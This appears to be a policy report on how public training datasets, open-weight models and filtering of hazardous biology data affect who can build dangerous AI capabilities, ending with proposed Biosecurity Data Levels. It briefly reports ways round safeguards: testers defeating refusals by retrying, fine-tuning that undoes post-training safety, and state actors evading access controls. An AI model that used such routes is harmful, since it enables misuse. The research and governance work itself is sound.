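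The illustration assumes everyone gains equally, but large firms already have private datasets and filters that may be as good as the new public dataset. Pilz and colleagues point out that leading developers can afford large research teams and increasingly keep their methods secret. Mertens and colleagues found that every major developer they studied got more out of its compute than small developers did. The estimated advantage ranged from 2.3-fold for DeepSeek to about 60-fold for Microsoft, though they can't say how much of it comes from data.

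Unequal gains have two consequences. The first is that the release helps small developers catch up a little. If a leader uses 1,000 times as much compute as a newcomer and gains nothing from the dataset, a multiplier of 2 for the newcomer cuts the ratio of their effective compute from 1,000 to 500. On the logarithmic scale that relates compute to test scores, this closes a tenth of the gap. A multiplier of 12 would close a little over a third.

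The other consequence is that fewer actors newly cross the threshold. In the case where k is 3 and a is 1, ten actors can already afford the model and 20 more have at least a third of the money needed. If half of those 20 already hold equally good private data, those ten had crossed the threshold before the release. The dataset then raises the total from 20 to 30, an increase of 50%, whereas the simple formula gives a tripling.

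### What the same actor could download

The power law and the three-actor example both cover only people who train their own models. Pilz and colleagues drop this restriction later in their paper because some developers publish their models' parameters, and anyone with enough hardware can then run such a model, however much it cost to train.

To find what a dataset adds, a steward should compare the model an actor could train with it to the best model the actor could get without it. The main alternatives are downloading an open-weight model, distilling a stronger model and crawling the web for training data. The dataset gives the actor a new ability only if it yields a better model than all three would.

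Downloading an open-weight model usually saves more than training one on a better dataset. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is about 70 times the compute for Comma, or $12–19 million at the same chip prices. A dataset with a multiplier of 2 would halve that cost, while downloading Kimi K2.5 avoids all of it, along with the cost of the researchers.

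The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are now a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) that tracks capability over time on one scale. A model's lag is the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

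Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis, based on its own capability index, gives an average lag of four months for the period from January 2026. An earlier entry in its *Open-weight models* put the lag at around three months in October 2025.

These figures have several limitations. The first model to pass a given score tends to have had some luck on the test, as *How far behind are open models?* points out. Testing more closed models than open ones makes the lag look longer than it is. The lag measures how long ago closed models reached the level open models have now, which may differ from how long open models will take to reach today's frontier. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb, reports that in June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 had an index score of 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, when the best closed model already had 60.

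The choice of tests greatly affects how far open-weight models appear to trail the leader. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis revised its main index so that tests with private questions or answers made up 60% of the weight. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58, a gap of 12 points compared with three on the previous version. The gap may have widened because developers had tuned open-weight models to the public tests. But the revision also added harder tasks, which may explain some of the change. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on one of the tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0.

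For a steward worried about misuse, open models' lag behind closed ones on dangerous abilities matters more than their average lag. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports how GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did on hacking tests. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the lag for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, on a different set of tests.

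AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its testing. One of the open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Someone who wanted that ability would have had little reason to train a model on web text.

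The largest downloadable models need expensive servers to run. Someone with a single consumer graphics card has to use a smaller model, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models of that size match frontier models within a year or less. Even without a new dataset, then, this person can use a capable model that is about a year out of date.

A public dataset can still spread an ability indirectly, by helping a developer who will publish the weights. Its effect then depends on how much sooner the first such developer passes the threshold. If the developer's training compute grows by a factor of g each year, a multiplier of k brings the date forward by log k ÷ log g years. If g is 4, the rate at which Anthropic's spending is growing, a multiplier of 2 brings it forward by six months and a multiplier of 1.2 by about seven weeks. The smaller multiplier is more realistic for the companies behind the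 best open-weight models, because they probably already have web data about as good as any public corpus.

### Distilling a stronger model or crawling the web

To distil a model, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, called the teacher, and trains its own model on the good answers. The teacher can be a closed model used through a paid interface, but the companies that sell access usually forbid distillation and may close the developer's account. If the developer downloads an open-weight teacher instead, nobody can cut off its access. Once the teacher exists, the second model may need little compute to train, as with Minitron 4B.

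A distilled model may copy some of its teacher's abilities better than others. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Kimi K3 trails American models by a wide margin on cyber exploits and suggests that distillation may be the reason. This is plausible, because closed models refuse many hacking requests and so leave fewer good answers to copy. Less compute or less training on security tasks could also explain the gap. If distillation is the cause, it is a weaker substitute for data in the areas where companies restrict their models most.

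Actors rarely need to crawl the web themselves, because Common Crawl already offers its archive for free. Filtering is the hard part, and how much an actor gains from a filtered dataset depends heavily on what they would otherwise have used. In the Apple experiments, the multiplier over the unfiltered pool was more than twice the multiplier over DCLM-Baseline. A steward who compares a new dataset with raw web text will therefore exaggerate what it adds.

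Neither method can recover information that is absent from both the web and the teacher, such as printed books that nobody has scanned or recordings of a little-used language.

### Fully open models against open-weight models

The best open-weight models do not come with their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provides the training data information the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The strongest open-weight model in December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the strongest fully open one is considerably weaker.

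Which model that is depends on how much of the data a developer has to publish. If a large part is enough, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 family is a good candidate. Unsloth's page for one 74-billion-parameter version, *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*, lists Nvidia's public pretraining and post-training collections. Under a stricter standard, the best candidate is probably Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2's *Olmo 3*, from November 2025, offers "full traceability back to training data". Ai2 released an update, Olmo 3.1, the following month.

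Raschka's figures put an upper limit on how well Nvidia's and Ai2's models score. Both developers are American, and the best American open-weight model, Ergo, scores 323 points, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 368 for the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Assuming the index covers Nvidia's and Ai2's models, none of them scores higher than Ergo, so they are at least about six months behind the closed frontier.

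The true gap is probably much wider for Olmo 3. Its largest version has 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, that takes a little over 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a fifth of the estimate for Kimi K2.5. Ai2's newest pretrained models are even smaller. *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, describes five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, meant for researchers who study how models learn on modest compute.

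The developers of the strongest open-weight models also spend more on compute and post-training, so the gap doesn't prove that public data are worse than private data. It still affects who benefits from a public dataset. Someone who only wants the most capable model they can run will choose an open-weight one. People who accept a weaker, fully open model usually need to know what it was trained on, either to audit it or to build a service for a public body that has to account for its sources. The Swiss consortium that Mozilla describes trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the data and training code with the weights. Someone planning an attack has little use for this transparency, so releasing general text mainly benefits legitimate users.

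### Where a public dataset still adds something

The case for caution is much stronger with small scientific models, because compute hardly limits who can train them. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, required only about 10²⁰ FLOP. At the prices used for Comma, that much compute would cost $200–330. They warn that similarly specialised models, such as those that predict how viral proteins interact with a host, could help someone develop a weapon without much compute.

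The power-law illustration does not hold in such a case. Almost everyone can already afford the training run, and someone who lacks the measurements can't make up for them by spending more. Access to the records and the skill to use them limit the number of builders, and a release removes the first limit for everyone at once. If a model trained on the same records is already public, the release adds much less, so a steward should look for one before deciding.

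General open-weight models are also a poorer substitute in science than in other areas. One of the two widest gaps Artificial Analysis reports is on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks that a model carries out by running software. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34%, and the best model whose weights were available at the time scored 13%.

Rare languages are another case where the alternatives to a public dataset are weak, but the danger is much lower. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Little recorded speech in such a language can be crawled from the web, and there may be no competent model to distil from. A public collection could therefore greatly expand what people can build, and transcribing speech is far from any capability threshold that worries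 regulators. The people who hold the recordings may still not want to release them publicly. The broadcaster's licence keeps its recordings with the communities that provided them.

Reasoning traces are harder to classify. A trace is a step-by-step solution, and developers use many of them in post-training to teach a model to work through a task before answering. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several small Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them traces from its R1 model, and greatly improved their performance in mathematics. If each example had 5,000 tokens, one pass over them with a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or around $500 at the prices above. Almost anyone who can afford a single server could use such a dataset.

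How much a collection of traces adds depends on where they came from. If an open-weight model generated them, a competent developer could generate more, and most users would do better to download the model. Releasing the traces saves developers time and some compute. The same is true when a program produces the training tasks. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from 1 December 2026, presents a 4-billion-parameter research agent trained entirely in simulated search environments. Ai2 published the data and code, and the framework generates new search tasks automatically.

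Traces written by human experts can contain knowledge that no available model has. A chemist's record of why a synthesis failed and how she fixed it contains information that rarely appears in published papers. A few thousand such records could be more useful to a developer than billions of tokens of web text. If the work they describe is hazardous, a steward should assess them as scientific data, even if the file is small.

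## Testing what happens when hazardous data are removed

Experiments on both language models and protein models show that removing hazardous documents from the training data measurably reduces a model's knowledge of the hazardous subject and usually has little effect on its other capabilities. But the protection lasts only while the removed documents are hard to get, which matters more to the steward of a public dataset than to a company training a single model.

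AI companies already do some data filtering. OpenAI says in the documentation for its open-weight model that it filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), researchers at EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford, point out in *Deep Ignorance* that none of the companies reporting such work has given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. The useful evidence therefore comes from a handful of published experiments, including their own.

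### How the test works

Like a compute-multiplier comparison at a single budget, the test compares two models that differ only in their training data. The experimenter trains one on the whole dataset and the other on a copy without the suspect subset, then tests both on the hazardous subject and on everything else, especially neighbouring subjects such as ordinary biology, where an imprecise filter lowers performance most.

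Filtering shrinks the dataset, so experimenters have to make up for the lost data or the model trained on the filtered set will be generally worse. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a study from Anthropic, drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that it had as many examples as the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one full pass over the data.

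Raw scores understate the effect, because they include what a model gets by guessing. Chen and colleagues therefore calculate the share of the above-chance score that survives:

share kept = (filtered score − chance) ÷ (unfiltered score − chance)

With chance at 25%, if the unfiltered model scores 45% and the filtered one 35%, half of the measurable knowledge has gone.

Both teams used questions from WMDP, a public benchmark of facts that are individually harmless but related to weapons. Its biology part has about 1,270 questions, and many are easy to guess. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three language models given only the answer options each got more than half right. O'Brien's team dropped the 405 questions that all three guessed correctly. They also made a harder version in which the model is never shown the options together, and the experimenter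 checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability.

Even a clean version of WMDP measures only recall of facts, not whether a model could help someone through months of laboratory work.

The test is also expensive. One of O'Brien and colleagues' training runs took about 15,600 H100-hours, so a matched pair would cost about $125,000 at $4 per H100-hour. Much smaller models would cost less but may not work. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because they could not afford models large enough to show real dangerous abilities. Even on medical exams, their models below 1.8 billion parameters scored too low for a meaningful comparison. Cheap runs that can rank two web datasets may therefore fail to show what a filter removed.

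### How text filters work, and what they remove by mistake

Running a good classifier over hundreds of millions of documents takes a lot of compute, so O'Brien and colleagues screened the documents for keywords first. They used a language model to extract about 6,200 technical terms from scientific papers that experts had labelled as related to biological threats. Any document containing at least two of the terms went to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, which estimated how likely the document was to be hazardous. The keyword screen cleared more than 91% of the pretraining documents, which needed no further check. Building and running the pipeline took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model.

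On labelled test sets, the keyword screen caught 98% of the target documents, but 42 to 56% of what it flagged was harmless. Its keywords include ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

The error rate was probably much higher on the real corpus, because about a third of the documents in the larger test set were hazardous and very few web pages are. The keywords alone flagged 8.4% of 410 million documents, or about 35 million. The pipeline removed 0.94% when the classifier was added and set to remove only documents it rated more likely hazardous than not. If the classifier was right, nearly nine in ten of the documents that the keywords flagged were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues chose to accept removing harmless documents in order to catch more hazardous ones. In the two-stage filter they used for their main results, the classifier removed any document it gave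 more than about a 1% chance of being hazardous.

Filtering out passages instead of whole documents preserves more useful data. Rathi and Radford trained a classifier to label individual tokens as medical or not, then hid the medical ones from the model. For any given loss of medical knowledge, their models kept more knowledge of biology than models trained with whole documents removed. A steward could likewise redact a paragraph from a long report and publish the rest.

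A classifier's test score is a poor guide to how well it will filter training data. Chen and colleagues compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best, a large model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) given written instructions, had an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of hazardous documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are truly hazardous, and a perfect score is 1. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on everything, so the team used it only to recheck documents the small one had flagged. This combination failed, as a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The test documents were synthetic, and Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differed too much from them. A steward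 who checks a filter only against labelled samples could also overestimate how well it works.

### What filtered language models lose

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a final 50 billion tokens that included more scientific papers and worked questions. They tried different filters at each stage. The first two columns show scores on tests of dangerous biology, where random guessing would score 25%.

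| Filter in pretraining / final stage | Multiple choice, guessable questions removed | Options scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Keywords / keywords | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Keywords / keywords and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Keywords and classifier / same | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

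Filtering removed 84 to 100% of the above-chance score when the model could not compare the answer options, but only 42 to 50% on ordinary multiple choice, so "near chance" describes only the first result. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for choosing among options. They also tested whether the filtered models were simply less used to the multiple-choice format. Extra practice with such questions raised the scores of the filtered and unfiltered models by about two points each, so the gap between them remained.

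These filters reduced general ability only slightly, with a largest loss of 1.7 points on MMLU. The apparent improvement in the third row comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. That score also rose eight to ten points after the extra multiple-choice training, so it seems to depend on details unrelated to biology.

The effect in Anthropic's study was smaller. Filtering lowered the score on dangerous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which cut the above-chance score by a third. At that setting, the team found no significant loss in general knowledge, chemistry and biology, prose or code, but the results for mathematics were noisy. Anthropic did not disclose the model's size, and the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so there was little dangerous capability to remove. Moving the classifier's threshold changes the trade-off between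 removing dangerous knowledge and keeping useful knowledge, and an over-aggressive filter damages ordinary chemistry and biology first.

Larger models seem to lose more capability when data are removed. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, removing whole documents worsened predictions of medical text as much as cutting training compute about 30-fold. Removing tokens was equivalent to a cut of more than 7,000-fold. The 7,000-fold figure is weaker evidence than the trend across model sizes. The runs span only two to three orders of magnitude of compute, so Rathi and Radford must have extended the baseline curve below their smallest model to calculate it.

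Filtering works less well against bad behaviour than against knowledge. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a technical fact is precise and comes from a few documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness almost anywhere. If they are right, filtering works much better on a dataset with a few dangerous records than on one whose general tone is the problem.

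### How long the ignorance lasts

Developers usually try to make a model safe in post-training, by teaching it to refuse or by disrupting its processing of a dangerous subject. Anyone with an open-weight model's parameters can generally undo this within a few hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models held up much longer, still scoring below the unfiltered model after up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of training on papers about the filtered subject. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text defeated circuit breaking, one of the best post-training methods, but taught the filtered models nothing about dangerous biology.

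As O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, 10,000 steps is not very many, and someone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands more. They expect suitable data to be harder to obtain. WMDP's developers reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, which are fairly harmless substitutes for hazardous data. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post on the same experiment, therefore describes the models as tamper-resistant rather than tamper-robust. EleutherAI hopes that resistance is enough against people who lack data.

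A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they had it. Circuit breaking helped here because it interferes with how a model processes the subject, whether the facts come from training or the prompt. Combining it with filtering generally worked better than either method alone, but no combination the team tried withstood every attack.

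### Protein models trained without viruses

Developers of biological models have adopted filtering more openly than developers of language models. For the public version of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, EvolutionaryScale removed training data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. In February 2025, Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* announced that the institute was sharing the training data, code and parameters of Evo 2, a model that learns from DNA. The developers had left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a 2026 commentary, notes that this omission weakened Evo 2's predictions about human viruses.

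Nobody has published an Evo 2 trained with the missing viruses, so no matched model exists to show how much omitting them weakened the model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) ran a matched comparison on a family of smaller models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The team, from AISI, Oxford and other institutions, used the design of ESM-2, which learns by predicting hidden amino acids in protein sequences. They trained models with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens.

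The full dataset had about 49.5 million sequences. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the total. Wider filters removed proteins from viruses that infect any complex organism (0.26%), from all viruses (0.88%), and from all viruses plus similar proteins found elsewhere (4.8%).

The damage to viral predictions grew with model size, because models trained without viruses improved less as they got larger. In one test, the models predicted how mutations change a protein and were scored by rank correlation with laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the correlation on viral proteins by 0.196 for the unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 for the model trained without viruses. On non-viral proteins, the two gains were nearly identical, at 0.232 and 0.231.

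The average decline in performance hides large differences between virus families. In the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viruses, about 77.5% of the decline in predicting viral sequences came from one family, Retroviridae, which includes HIV. The unfiltered models were best at predicting this family, so filtering had the most ability to remove there. On the mutation test, Retroviridae was the only family with a statistically clear decline, while the family that includes influenza hardly changed. Stewards who are told that a filter "reduces viral capability" should therefore ask which viruses the claim covers.

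Wider filtering brought diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many sequences made the loss on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as large. The narrower filters mainly affected the families they removed, because the models learned little about one viral family from the others. These results are encouraging for proposals to protect a small set of records and leave the rest open.

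These results come from one type of model, with a single training run for each combination of size and filter. The tests measure prediction on viral proteins, and nobody has yet worked out how a given change in those scores relates to the risk of harm. Maiwald and colleagues also found that anyone who has the removed data can restore the lost performance with few resources.

### The dataset as a point of control

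A developer who filters its own training data therefore protects little while the removed data stay public, because others can still train models on them. The stewards of public data control that access. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering may need to be combined with controls on access to the models or to the data. They see their results as encouraging for data controls, since their models needed examples from a viral family to perform well on that family.

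How much a steward can achieve by removing records from a dataset depends on whether the same records are available elsewhere. Arc's published training set leaves out the viruses, so models trained on it unchanged have the same gap. This helps because most developers probably use a dataset as they find it, and few have any reason to add viral genomes. However, it does little to stop someone who wants those genomes, because most of the relevant sequences are already in public archives.

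By contrast, a laboratory that holds the only copy of new, unpublished measurements can keep the hazardous part out of every outside model by withholding it, including models whose developers would never have filtered their data. Proposals to grade new biological data, such as the Biosecurity Data Levels, are based on this reasoning. For records that have already spread, the remaining protection has to come from other measures, such as screening DNA orders.

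Publishing the removed material separately would defeat the purpose of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the documents they had filtered out, even though these concern only proxy knowledge. A steward who publishes a dataset filtered for safety should be equally careful with the list of removed records, because it points readers to the hazardous data.

### The cost to science and the problem of search

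Critics of filtering, some of them at companies that have tried it, argue that removing only text directly about weapons changes little, because the model can piece together much of the missing information from general science. They also argue that a filter broad enough to make a difference removes so much biology and chemistry that the model becomes less useful to the scientists who would benefit most. Anthropic's modest result is consistent with the first claim.

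O'Brien and colleagues' best reply is their experiment, in which a broad filter removed about 35 million documents and barely changed scores on general benchmarks. In the final stage of one version, they replaced the removed documents with ones that the keywords had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text roughly constant. After the experiment, EleutherAI was more worried about filtering too little than too much. Better classifiers should also remove fewer harmless documents.

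This answers the objection only in part. A model can keep its MMLU score and still be of little use to someone developing a vaccine, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks don't detect. They suggest that companies running their own models train them on filtered data and give trusted users access to a separate database of the withheld knowledge. A filtered model's ability to use hazardous information supplied in its prompt, otherwise a weakness, would then let it use the database when a vetted scientist needs it.

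Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" and describes an alternative called GRAM, which the research company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. During training, text on a dual-use subject such as virology updates only a set of extra neurons reserved for that subject. The developer can later delete those neurons or leave them in place for trusted users, so one training run with four subjects gives 16 versions of the model. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a subject's neurons worked about as well as never training on the data. Anthropic has not used the method in its products, and warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. GRAM needs the hazardous data, clearly labelled, so it would give a steward a reason to share such data with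 selected developers rather than destroy it.

The critics also argue that filtering matters less as models learn to do research. A model that can search the web does not need to have memorised a paper to use it, and the experiment with abstracts shows how well a filtered model can use what it reads. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model adds little. This reply is fair when someone needs a single fact, but less convincing when a model can find fifty papers, notice where they disagree and explain them to a beginner. As models get better at this, leaving a document out of the training set will protect less if it is still on the open web. Search cannot find data that nobody has published, so this objection weakens the case for withholding new hazardous records less than the case for filtering old ones.

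## Sorting scientific data by hazard and choosing who may use them

The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concludes that biologists have plenty of genetic sequences and protein structures for training AI models, but that good data on most other biological subjects are scarce. It calls data a "leading indicator" of what biological AI will be able to do, because developers can't train a model to predict a property until someone has assembled a large, clean dataset about it. AlphaFold, for example, depended on structures that researchers had already measured and deposited in the Protein Data Bank.

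The committee recommended that US agencies use this pattern as an early warning, in what it calls an "if-then" strategy. If researchers clearly link viral sequences to disease severity, for example, agencies should test whether models can now predict severity. If a model can, they should watch for attempts to misuse it. A steward can apply the same reasoning to a single release by asking what the new data would let a model do for the first time.

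In early 2025 the committee knew of no AI tool that could design a virus from scratch, and of no dataset that could train such a tool. That assessment is now partly out of date. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that a Stanford team announced in August 2026 that it had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus. Predicting how a virus will behave in people is harder, and the committee attributed models' weakness at this task partly to insufficient data.

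### Why new laboratory data are easier to control

Unlike web text, a new laboratory measurement starts out in one place. Producing it takes specialised equipment, trained staff and usually a grant. A funder can therefore set conditions before the work begins, and someone who is refused access can't easily repeat the experiment.

Functional data, which record what a sequence does rather than just the sequence itself, matter most here. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) identifies the lack of these data as a current barrier to more capable models. It also notes that automated laboratories, including ones rented remotely, can do a growing share of the work of producing them. Withholding data will protect less as the experiments behind them become cheaper to repeat.

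Companies already restrict much of their own data for commercial reasons. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that Steph Guerra, who led an August 2026 report on AI-enabled bioweapons from the research organisation RAND, was more concerned about open data from universities and research institutes. US law does little about such data. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026), a memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, points out that the federal programme for dangerous pathogens controls who may physically possess them but not who may access their genetic sequences, many of which are public.

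Jaime Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US security charity, argues for managing access to the very large datasets that laboratories will generate in the coming years. She says it is still unresolved how broad the controls need to be, and in particular whether they can be limited to data about human pathogens.

### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

The most detailed plan so far comes from US and British researchers in law, medicine and computing. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) proposes that governments and research funders restrict a narrow set of pathogen data and keep almost everything else open. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out the technical controls.

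More than 100 researchers endorsed an earlier and more general call for data controls than the *Science* framework, made after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. The framework builds on that call. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) incorrectly reported that the researchers had endorsed the framework itself.

The levels depend on whether the data describe only what viruses are made of or also how they behave. They also depend on what the viruses threaten, from complex organisms in general to animal populations and then people.

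| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Condition for access | Examples of technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed access | Access logs, alerts for unusual behaviour, limits on download volume |
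| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses from families likely to cause pandemics in animals, such as which hosts they infect | Accredited identity | As above, plus hardware keys and hidden watermarks |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses from families likely to infect humans, such as transmissibility | Approval of the particular use | As above, plus a trusted research environment and decoy records |
| BDL-4 | Traits that make variants more dangerous than known natural strains, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Pre-screening | As above, with stricter identity checks and a record of where data came from |

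The names imitate the biosafety levels that laboratories use for physical containment, but the two scales don't correspond. Work in a BSL-3 laboratory does not automatically produce BDL-3 data.

At BDL-1, the limit on download volume is the control aimed most directly at AI. A doctor comparing a patient's sample with known viruses needs a few records, while a developer training a model needs nearly all of them. Legitimate developers need bulk access too, so a steward would have to grant them a higher limit after checking who they are.

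Several controls for the upper levels barely work yet. Bloomfield, Berke and their co-authors acknowledge that watermarks are hard to preserve when someone edits the data, and that identifying people by how they type requires months of observation. They say that keeping sensitive data hidden throughout an analysis "may be very difficult or impossible". A steward starting today would have to rely mainly on verified accounts, hardware keys, logs and a secured computing system, all of which other fields already use.

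Identity checks alone will not stop well-organised states. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, two involving research to enhance dangerous viruses. Bettelheim and Owens report that the company associated significant dual-use research with state actors who "routinely evade our access controls". A state can give its scientists genuine university posts, which is one reason to keep the most hazardous records where even approved users can't copy them.

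Bloomfield and colleagues apply the levels only to newly created data, because existing records have already spread too widely. In an experiment by some of the same researchers, fine-tuning Evo 2 on viral sequences that its developers had left out of its training data improved its predictions about related viruses. The spread of existing records also limits how much BDL-1 can achieve, since restricting this year's viral sequences matters mainly when they are unlike anything already in public archives. The case for BDL-3 and BDL-4 is stronger because functional data are much scarcer.

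### How a trusted research environment works

In a trusted research environment, researchers send their code to the data, and the data never leave. The approach comes from health research, where OpenSAFELY in England and the US National COVID Cohort Collaborative let scientists analyse patient records this way. A project on restricted pathogen data would go through roughly the following steps.

1. The researcher and her institution sign an agreement that limits the data to a stated purpose and forbids dangerous uses. Some environments also require training.
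2. The steward gives her only the variables her project needs, and where possible a numerical summary of each sequence instead of the sequence itself.
3. She logs in with two forms of identification and works on an isolated machine. It accepts no connections from the internet, and the steward controls which software she can install. Some environments publish a log of every job.
4. When she wants to take out a result, a human reviewer checks it. In health research the reviewer looks for details that could identify a patient. For pathogen data the reviewer would also look for dangerous sequences, laboratory protocols and advice on improving them.

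The fourth step is difficult when the result is an AI model. A reviewer can read a table of averages, but nobody can read billions of parameters and confirm that they contain nothing hazardous. Models can memorise some of their training records, and even a model that has memorised none may be dangerous because of what it can predict. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore bar researchers from exporting the parameters of models trained on high-hazard data. They would allow other models to be exported after safety tests if the developers agreed to conditions on use.

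*All of Us*, a large US health study run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), already has a stricter rule. Researchers may build a model inside its online workbench but may not take any model out, because the programme fears losing control of the data. The National Academies committee concluded that *All of Us* may therefore be a poor example for data meant to train AI, though it shows how to keep a whole workflow inside one secured system. Judd, however, recommends copying its design for federal biological data, including data on pathogens. The disagreement matters more for ordinary biology, where the rule would prevent researchers from sharing useful tools, than for BDL-3 and BDL-4, where keeping the model inside is much of the purpose.

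The other difficulty is computing power. Health researchers mostly run statistical analyses, and the existing environments have not had to support large-scale AI training. Bloomfield and colleagues say that such training may need special clusters or a partnership with a large cloud company.

How much compute a secure facility needs depends on the model. Training the largest protein model in Maiwald and colleagues' filtering experiments took roughly 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. At the chip efficiency used earlier for Comma, that is about 4,700 H100-hours, or three days on 64 chips. A national laboratory could house that many chips in such a facility. A frontier language model needs around 90,000 times as much compute, so it could not realistically be trained there. A developer could reduce the compute needed inside by pretraining on open data elsewhere, then bringing in the parameters and fine-tuning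 them on the restricted records.

Someone then has to run the finished model for approved users. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) sorts biological AI tools into four risk levels and matches each to checks on users, ranging from none to documentation of each project and oversight by the user's institution. A developer can keep the parameters private and let people query the model over the internet, so it can monitor for misuse and withdraw access. NTI wants funders to provide free or cheap computing to developers who host their models this way.

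### A Pathogen Data Board

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write the rules for assigning datasets to levels and revisit them regularly as the science changed.

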